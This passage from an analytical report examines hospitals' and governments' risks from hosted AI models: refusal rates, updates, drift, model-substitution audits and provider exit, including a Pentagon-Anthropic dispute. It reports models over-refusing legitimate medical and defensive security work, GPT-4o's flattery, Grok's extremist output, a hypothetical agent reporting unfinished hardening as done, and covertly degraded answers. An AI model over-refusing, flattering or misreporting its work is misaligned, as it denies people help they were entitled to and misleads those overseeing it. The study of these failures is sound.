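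Difficulty doesn't explain this. Of the licensing questions that Fable 5 got wrong or refused, 83% were ones that all three other models answered correctly. On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 was usually the most accurate of the four. The researchers then reworded the rare disease task, removing the statement that the model was assisting a specialist, and recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases. Inherited metabolic disorders in children were the hardest to get through. (The paper presents its breakdown by source of case as a result of the original wording, but the counts add up only for the reworded test.)

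Most of the refusals appeared to come from a filter. In one set of 305, 87% were empty, which suggests they were blocked before the model wrote anything. The rest contained clinical reasoning, but the service stopped them anyway. Anthropic has described a biology and chemistry filter meant to catch help with weapons, and reported that it affects under 5% of sessions on average. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether that filter caused the refusals. They ran each exam question once, without any instructions from a hospital, so refusal rates in a working hospital might be very different. Anthropic has also since released newer versions of Fable.

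Biologists who design proteins face similar differences between providers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts, arranged in groups of three. Each group set the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one with clear potential for misuse, such as a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, though some refusals were presumably appropriate. Anthropic's models were much more likely to refuse than others, and nearly all their refusals fell under the same safety-policy reason. The researchers took this as a sign that the cause lay more in Anthropic's service than in the models' weights.

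Models that refused more prompts were not necessarily better at spotting dangerous ones. Youden's J measures this ability by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses all the dangerous prompts and no others scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting dangerous prompts.

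The best evidence from real security work concerns older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive and uselessly vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them). Even Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6% of requests.

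### Access for vetted users

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised defenders and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the requests that included it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. There is some reason to distrust such a claim, because an attacker can type the same words. But a hospital's security team can't prove its identity within a conversation, so someone has to verify it outside the conversation.

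Providers already make exceptions to their use restrictions for some customers. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* allows Anthropic to tailor its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos around then, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in court.

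An exception in the contract does not by itself stop a model from refusing requests. If the refusal comes from a filter, the provider must also exempt the account, and if it comes from training, the customer may need a different version of the model. The CDC case is encouraging, but it involved one large agency with government backing. A county hospital would have less leverage, and the provider decides who qualifies for an exception.

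*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers judge the request instead of the person making it. A provider would weigh how much an answer would help an attack against how much it would help defenders, and consider how often legitimate users make similar requests. This would help institutions too small to negotiate an exception, but it would do little for requests that are both very useful and very dangerous, because who is asking matters most in those cases.

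### Whether a refusal is a failure or a safeguard

In NIST's terms, a refusal is a loss of availability. As with a server failure, the immediate effect is that the user does not get the help they asked for. Michael made this argument after the Venezuelan operation, telling Fortune (2026) that he had wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight.

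Refusals are worse than server failures in one respect, because they depend on the subject of the request. They cluster around subjects that hospitals and security teams deal with in an emergency, such as poisons, pathogens and attacks on computers. Automated work suffers most, since one refused step can halt all the steps after it, and there may be nobody to rephrase the request.

The first argument for refusals is that they protect people outside the institution. Weidener and colleagues cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties. They also cite a 2023 demonstration in which chatbots took under an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens, and ways to make them, to students without expertise. Preventing even one serious misuse may justify a filter that delays a great many answers. The filter may also protect the institution itself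 by stopping a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password.

A provider may also defend a refusal on the grounds that the model can't do the task reliably, as Anthropic argued about autonomous warfare. That defence doesn't fit the medical refusals, because Fable 5 could probably have answered those questions well. The other defence is that refusing protects third parties, but it is hard to see whom a model protects by refusing to diagnose a child's metabolic disorder.

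A refusal can leave a hospital ward without an answer even when it is justified, so the hospital needs a fallback either way. Whether the refusal was justified matters more when the hospital asks the provider for an exemption, because the provider should grant one readily if the model refused a harmless request, but reluctantly if the request was dangerous.

### What a 0.5% refusal rate can hide

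Suppose a hospital network sends 20,000 requests a day to a model that refuses 0.5% of them, or 100 a day. One task, advising emergency staff on poisonings, accounts for 200 of the requests.

If the refusals are random and spread evenly, the poisoning task gets about one refusal a day, and someone can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of refusal, only one request every two days across the whole network would be refused twice.

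Now suppose that all 100 refusals fall on the poisoning task, because a filter misclassifies questions about toxic doses as threats. The network's overall refusal rate is still 0.5%, but half of the emergency department's requests are refused and other departments' requests all go through. Trying again doesn't help, because the subject itself triggers the filter. If each refusal leads to a five-minute call to a poisons centre, emergency staff lose more than eight hours a day in total.

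An ordinary spot check could miss this. If the network's managers drew 200 requests at random from all departments, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no refusals. If they instead tried ten different poisoning questions, each with a 50% chance of refusal, the chance of seeing no refusals would be about one in a thousand. Institutions should therefore measure refusals separately for each critical task, starting with those where a delay does the most harm.

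### Open refusals and secretly worse answers

A provider could deliberately answer a request badly instead of refusing to support it. For the poisoning task, suppose the provider secretly sends the same 100 requests a day to a weaker model, which gets the dose wrong one time in five. If staff catch half of the mistakes, ten patients a day are treated on bad advice. The service still appears to have improved, because the recorded refusal rate drops to zero.

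An open refusal delays those patients by five minutes. The hospital also learns that it has a problem, which it can take to the provider or solve with another product. The hospital would have to keep testing the model on questions whose answers it already knew to discover the weaker answers.

A model that secretly withholds help while pretending to give it fits the definition of a backdoor, and would count as manipulation even under Judge Henderson's narrow reading of § 4713. An open refusal is not a backdoor and would not count as manipulation under that reading. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, both could qualify as a supply chain risk, so a provider would gain no legal advantage from being open about its limits. That seems a poor incentive, because buyers are much safer with a provider that refuses than with one that pretends to help.

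Some practices fall between a refusal and a normal answer. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 describes passing flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This lowers the quality of some answers, but a hospital that knows about it can test the older model too. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this handover in their tests, where the service labelled all 1,945 refusals as coming from Fable 5. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models sometimes hedged on the riskiest prompts while still giving partial help. A count of refusals will not include these answers, though a reader may notice the hedging.

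Openness about refusals also depends on someone seeing them. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI security agent working alone could meet a refusal halfway through hardening a server and still report the job as finished. The institution would then believe the server was secure, even though the provider had concealed nothing. Software that runs a model unsupervised therefore has to treat a refusal as a failed step and alert a person.

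## The provider's power to change a model by update

Remote updates to a model are a risk to an institution because the provider decides what changes and when. A hospital may test a model on every critical task, find the refusal rates tolerable, and have to repeat the tests the next day because the provider has updated the model. Most updates fix faults or improve answers, and customers want them, but they may also have effects the provider did not intend.

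### What the provider can change, and how fast

The table gives typical times for a hosted model, where the provider controls every layer.

| Layer | Example of a change | Time from decision to effect | Does version pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | A new line about tone or a forbidden subject | Minutes | Usually not, if the provider adds the instructions |
| Filters | A lower threshold for blocking requests | Minutes, or weeks if the provider retrains the filter | Usually not |
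| Serving software | A security patch, or a cheaper way to run the model | Hours or days | No |
| Weights | A newly trained version | Weeks or months of training, then hours or days to release | Yes, until the provider retires the old version |

Providers usually test new weights at length before releasing them. But an instruction is only text, so one employee may be able to change it in a few minutes, and the change can reach every user, as new weights would.

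### Pinning, staged release and rollback

Providers often sell the same model under two kinds of name. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o to software developers under that plain name, which it could redirect to a newer version, and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A bank whose software uses the plain name gets new versions automatically. It can instead pin the version by using a dated name, and test the next version before switching.

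Pinning normally keeps only the weights the same, which preserves the model's faults as well as its strengths. The provider can still tighten a filter or patch the serving software, and the bank would not want it to leave a security hole open just to keep the system unchanged. The bank also has to trust the provider that the version name still refers to the same weights, because it has no file to check. If the bank bought its assistant from a software vendor, the vendor may choose the version.

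In a staged release, the provider sends an update to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and watches for trouble before sending it to the rest. This works well for crashes, which show up immediately. Subtler faults can pass through every stage, especially if the provider measures the wrong thing. Rollback means returning to the previous version, which the provider must have kept ready. It stops further harm but does not correct letters already sent or treatment already given.

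### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to how it had trained the new version. In this kind of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers and pushes the model towards those that score well. The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of the one that had kept flattery in check.

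OpenAI had tested the update and tried it on a small group of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway. Like the faulty training score, the user trial largely measured whether users were pleased.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Developers who had pinned a dated version should not have received the update, but people using ChatGPT could not pin a version. If a doctor asked ChatGPT about a mistaken diagnosis that weekend, it might have praised the diagnosis.

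### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two public failures in 2025 that began with changes to instructions. Both affected Grok's account on X, the social network, where users can ask it questions in public.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and broke its internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, require a review before employees could change them, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

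Less than two months later, late on 7 July, xAI updated the software that prepared requests for Grok. The company said the update added outdated instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. The faulty software was active for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause, so pinning the weights would not have prevented the incident.

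The May edit is a borderline case of a provider changing its model, because xAI said it had not authorised the edit. A customer could hardly have distinguished it from an authorised edit, since both would arrive through the same channel. On 14 July, within a week of the second failure, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. The versions of Grok that the Pentagon has since put on GenAI.mil differ from the public one, so a fault in the X account would not necessarily affect them.

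### A new version in 2026

A new version can also make a model worse for one group of customers while improving it for most others. In tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused far more medical questions than its predecessors, so a hospital whose software moved to it automatically could have lost answers it used to get. The provider may have accepted these refusals in order to block help with weapons, so they were not necessarily a mistake. The hospital could have avoided the problem by staying with the older model while it tested Fable 5 on its own questions.

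### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The most disruptive software update of recent years came from the security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 (UTC), it sent its Falcon software a small file describing new signs of an attack. The file made Falcon look for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, so Falcon read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, Windows crashed too.

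Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The harm was accidental, and happened because a bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the faulty file through.

CrowdStrike let customers keep the main Falcon program one or two versions behind the latest, which is a form of version pinning. This gave careful customers little protection because the faulty file belonged to a separate stream of rapid updates, which went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged release for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

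CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. A hosted model is easier to repair because the provider can restore the old version for every customer on its own servers. However, a model that has become slightly too agreeable is harder to notice than a machine that won't start, and it may go on influencing decisions for weeks.

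### What signing an update proves

A supplier signs an update so that customers can check where it came from. The supplier computes a checksum of the file and uses a secret key to turn the checksum into a signature. The customer uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature fits the file. If it does, someone with the supplier's secret key signed the file, and nobody has altered it since.

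Checking an update's signature stops an outsider from sending a hospital a doctored model under the provider's name. It does not show that the update is safe, or that the provider tested it properly. The Russian spies who compromised SolarWinds added their code before the company signed its updates, so the malicious versions carried valid signatures. CrowdStrike's faulty file came from CrowdStrike itself, so even a perfect check of its origin would have let it through.

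A signature is least useful when the customer distrusts the supplier. If the Pentagon fears that Anthropic might tamper with its own model, a signature proving that the model came from Anthropic does not rule out such tampering.

### What the court record shows about Claude

The Pentagon's Claude models were much harder to change than ChatGPT or Grok. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not access the copy in use. The copy was static, meaning it could not degrade or change on its own. Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software and had to train a new model to replace it completely.

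The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, though it responded to the Pentagon's feedback. The Pentagon also decided when to start using a new model.

The government's description of the danger changed as these facts emerged.

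| Document | Main danger described |
|---|---|
| Michael's memorandum, 2 March 2026 | Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation; a new version might also contain an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" |
| Michael's first court declaration, 17 March | Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation |
| Michael's second declaration, 24 March | The risk that comes with model updates |
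| Government briefs seeking final judgment | Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version; its real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" |

Judge Lin treated the shift as a sign that officials had found their reasons after making the decision. A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon misunderstood the technology and dropped a bad argument once it learned better. The original memorandum did include the worry about new versions, as a secondary point. But Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if officials had asked before acting, which was one of Lin's reasons for finding that the company deserved advance notice.

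The revised theory also fits poorly with Hegseth's ultimatum. Hegseth had offered to drop the threatened designation if Anthropic accepted the "all lawful uses" term. But the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments", whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, accepting the term could not have removed the danger.

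On the evidence before her, Lin had good reason to reject the theory. The government did not show that its tests would miss a subverted model, or claim that its audit of the existing Anthropic software had found any wrongdoing. She also noted that many other defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. These points do not establish that the Pentagon's tests would catch a well-hidden backdoor. The government could have made a stronger case with research like Lamerton and Roger's, in which auditors missed a planted loyalty, but it would still have needed a reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic in particular.

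### Systems "trapped in amber"

In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the § 4713 designation, it told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin's preliminary ruling had depended on the same factual question.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the court majority's September opinion that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will eventually need a new version of the model, which Anthropic will have trained.

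The majority is right that refusing updates has drawbacks. Newer models are more capable, and attackers keep finding ways to trick the old ones. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs military AI that can be modified and upgraded as well as systems that work today. A customer that locks out its provider also gives up quick repairs. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight by changing its instructions, but a ministry that had locked out its provider would have to write and install such a fix itself.

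How long an institution should wait before accepting an update depends on how much testing can find. Suppose an intelligence office uses a model to screen 10,000 reports a month. The current version misses something important in 200 of them, and a new version would do so in 150. Each month of delay means about 50 extra misses. If one update in ten is bad, and a bad one causes 2,000 extra misses before anyone notices, installing every update immediately would cause an average of 200 extra misses per update.

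If a month of testing catches half of the bad updates, it prevents about 100 misses while the delay causes 50, so the office should test. A second month that catches half of the remaining bad updates prevents about 50 misses and causes about as many. After that, waiting causes more misses than testing prevents.

These figures apply to careless updates, whose faults show up in ordinary use. A deliberately subverted version with a well-chosen trigger might pass every test, so the office could wait a year and learn almost nothing more about it. To reduce that risk, the office would have to limit what the model can do, check important results by other means, or stop taking models from a provider it has reason to suspect.

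This is the best argument for the Pentagon's position, because a customer that has to keep accepting new models cannot rely on testing alone if it believes the provider may be hostile. But the argument is not evidence for that belief, and it applies equally to the companies that would replace Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also faulted Hegseth for failing to consider "operational controls" as a less drastic measure. The Pentagon already had one such control, the power to refuse a new version.

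The Pentagon's control over when new models arrived also weakens the claim of urgency. Lin reasoned that concerns about future models therefore could not justify skipping advance notice to Anthropic. The Pentagon could have blocked new versions and heard Anthropic's side while it kept using the version it had tested, which it was already prepared to do for up to 180 days.

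## Drift in a model's behaviour

A model's answers may change months after an institution has tested it, even if the institution keeps using the same named version. The cause of this behaviour drift may lie with the provider, the cloud company or the institution itself.

### Why fixed weights do not wear out

Running a model for ten years does not change its weights, and anyone who holds the file can confirm this with a checksum. Given the same input, the model gives each possible next word the same probability, apart from tiny rounding differences.

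Two identical requests to an unchanged model can get different answers. Most services choose each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, answers can vary because computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt with the randomness switched off gave 80 different answers. This variation is noise rather than drift because the overall pattern of answers stays the same, but it makes drift harder to spot, since a single changed answer doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has changed.

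| Cause of drift | What changes | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed substitution | Another model answers some or all requests under the old name | Whoever runs the service |
| Compression | The operator stores each weight with fewer digits, which cuts costs and slightly alters the answers | Whoever runs the service |
| Fault in the serving software | A bug affects where requests go or how the software picks words | Whoever runs the service |
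| Changed surroundings | The instructions, documents or tools that the model works with | Whoever maintains them, often the institution |
| A changing world | The right answers, or the kinds of case that come in | The institution, by supplying current information or changing models |

Substituting or compressing a model changes its weights but not its name. The other causes of drift don't change the weights. For example, suppose a hospital's assistant looks up doses in a folder of guidelines. If someone adds a new guideline without deleting the old one, the assistant may quote either. If the laboratory starts reporting blood sugar in different units, a calculation that used to be right becomes wrong.

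When the world changes, a model can give the same answers as before and be wrong more often. For example, a bank's fraud model may still recognise last year's scams but miss the new ones criminals have switched to. Isolated deployments are especially exposed to this because they get new versions only when their operators install them.

Michael warned that Claude might drift as Anthropic introduced new data, but this did not apply to the static copy the Pentagon already had. The system around that copy could still have drifted because of the Pentagon's own documents and tools.

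### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI openly offered these versions to developers as separate snapshots, but anyone who used "GPT-4" without choosing a snapshot would have experienced the difference as drift.

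One task was to judge whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 98% in March to 2% in June, according to the first results, which Confino (2023) reported in Fortune in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple*.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Most of the apparent collapse was therefore a change in which answer the model guessed.

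Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which is close to chance, because the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The March version did much better than the critics' test would suggest, probably because the revised study used easier composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even and can be recognised as composite from their last digit.

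The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Asking for reasoning had raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points, but raised the June version's by only 0.1. Meanwhile, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

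Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can change behaviour a great deal without removing a capability. They concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. The evidence on prime numbers supports them, because neither version had shown that it could reliably tell whether a number without an easy factor was prime.

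An institution relies on a model's behaviour, so its software can break whether the model's capabilities have changed or only its behaviour has. In the programming test, GPT-4's June version added extra text around its code, so the answers no longer ran without editing, even where the code itself may have been correct. The distinction is more useful when the institution tries to fix the problem, because new instructions may restore a behaviour, but if the model has lost a capability, the institution needs a different one.

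### Checking which model is answering

A customer of a hosted model has to judge it from its answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model). The nine companies running them all claimed to serve Llama models whose weights Meta has published. The researchers ran the published weights themselves to get reference answers, then compared the two sets by counting how often two answers had the same character in the same position. If an endpoint serves the published model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another.

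Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Compression or a wrongly applied setting can also change a model's answers, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity substituted another model. Different answers aren't necessarily worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with any tested provider before publication.

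Later researchers looked for tests that were cheaper or harder for a dishonest provider to evade. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals by their text, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The test from *Model Equality Testing* also did only about as well as guessing when a compressed model supplied just 20% of the answers.

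*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this kind of partial substitution. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the test corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain surprising. The researchers also tried two older tests, the one by Gao and colleagues and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Neither detected a 10% substitution when set to tolerate the same honest differences.

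Customers can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT against published weights, so they can only compare such a model with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to model endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities each service reported for the first token of its answer. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

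Most services don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to possible next words. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore looked for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. They detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another with about twice as many parameters. A customer that didn't read the changelog could easily have missed the switch.

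Karvonen and colleagues propose a stricter check for open-weight models. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), they should get almost the same text. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest.

The table gives the main results. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

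| Study | What the auditor needs | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text and the published weights | Median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations, at a 5% false alarm rate | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Word probabilities, which 23% of endpoints reveal | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Text only | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
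| Karvonen and colleagues | Text, the published weights and a shared seed | AUC above 0.999 for heavy compression, after 300 tokens | Nothing extra for the provider; the auditor reruns the model |
| Mei and colleagues | Text and the published weights | Detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% substitution; false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of ordinary honest endpoints | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests, plus a few minutes of computing |

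A small hospital can afford these tests, but none of them can prove what happened. The test by Mei and colleagues almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, when the answers were long. It also flagged an endpoint that was serving the correct model in at least 79% of audits, because the endpoint added its own system instructions. Serving software alone can shift benchmark scores enough to change how models rank, according to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026). A failed test is therefore a good reason to question a provider, but it is weak evidence of fraud.

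A model's behaviour can also depend on who sells access to it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 answers differed statistically from the official model's. An institution can avoid this problem by buying from the model's provider or an authorised cloud company.

Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A more practical option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3%, although each user waited about 16% longer for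 the first word. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Providers can also cause drift by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that had made Claude's answers worse since August. All three were in the infrastructure that serves the model, so pinning the model version would not have protected customers.

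- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes chose words that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious errors.
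- At about the same time, new code exposed an old compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low fault rate can affect many people. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once. In practice the bad answers were more concentrated, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

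Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed from one platform to another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The company finished correcting the routing on its own platforms and Google's on 16 September, six weeks after the fault began.

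Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that, but the technical details point much more to accidents than to cost-cutting.

### How many cases it takes to notice

A hospital that watches for mistakes needs a surprising number of cases to be sure that something has changed. Suppose a model that sorts emergency patients makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The standard formula for the number of cases needed from each version is:

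n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 takes about 3,800 cases from before the change and 3,800 from after it. A hospital that sorts 250 patients a day would need about 15 days to collect the second set, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every patient. By then the model would have made about 38 extra mistakes.

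Rare errors are far harder to track. If a potentially fatal mistake rises from 1 to 1.5 in every 10,000 cases, the same proportional increase, the formula gives a required sample of about 780,000 cases per version. The same hospital would need more than eight years to detect the increase.

The hospital can detect a change with fewer cases by rerunning a fixed set of past cases, because it can then compare the old and new answers to each one. If the change only adds mistakes, about 800 cases are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. Detecting the rare mistake would still take about 160,000. For rare, grave errors, the hospital therefore has to pick test cases likely to provoke them, such as those involving unusual poisonings or very small children. It also needs a person or a separate system to check any answer that could kill someone.

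The hospital can use cheap hourly checks, like those in Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study, to decide when to rerun its expensive tests, but the checks don't show whether the answers have become worse. The hospital would have to set the alarm threshold high, because checking every hour at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm a day, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

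## Losing the provider

When a provider exits, an institution may be left with no model, or with a working copy it no longer has permission to run. If a model is only drifting, the institution can keep using it while it looks for the cause. The harm from an exit depends mostly on how much warning the institution gets and whether it may keep running a copy it already holds.

| Cause of exit | Who decides | Example |
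|---|---|---|
| Retirement of a version | The provider | OpenAI gave developers three months to leave GPT-4.5 in 2025 |
| Commercial withdrawal | The provider | Windsurf, a maker of coding software, said in June 2025 that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice |
| Insolvency | Creditors, a court or a liquidator | Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to build apps, collapsed in May 2025 |
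| Regional ban | The provider | OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places in June 2024 that it would block them in about two weeks |
| Sanctions or export rules | A government, often a foreign one | Microsoft suspended services to an Indian oil refiner in July 2025 |
| Order from the institution's own government | That government | US agencies stopped using Claude in 2026 |

A regional ban can affect institutions outside the region. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than half owned by entities in places such as China, wherever the companies operate. A Chinese bank's London branch could therefore lose access.

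An institution that has a copy of the model on its own machines can keep using it if the provider goes bankrupt or retires the version, but not if the institution is ordered to stop. The Pentagon gave up working copies of Claude because its own leadership told it to, and holding the weights in escrow would not have helped either.

### How quickly civilian agencies lost Claude

President Trump's order of 27 February allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War", and most civilian agencies acted as if they had no time at all. That same Friday the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform. It also dropped the company from its main purchasing schedule, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.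 The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced what other agencies did:

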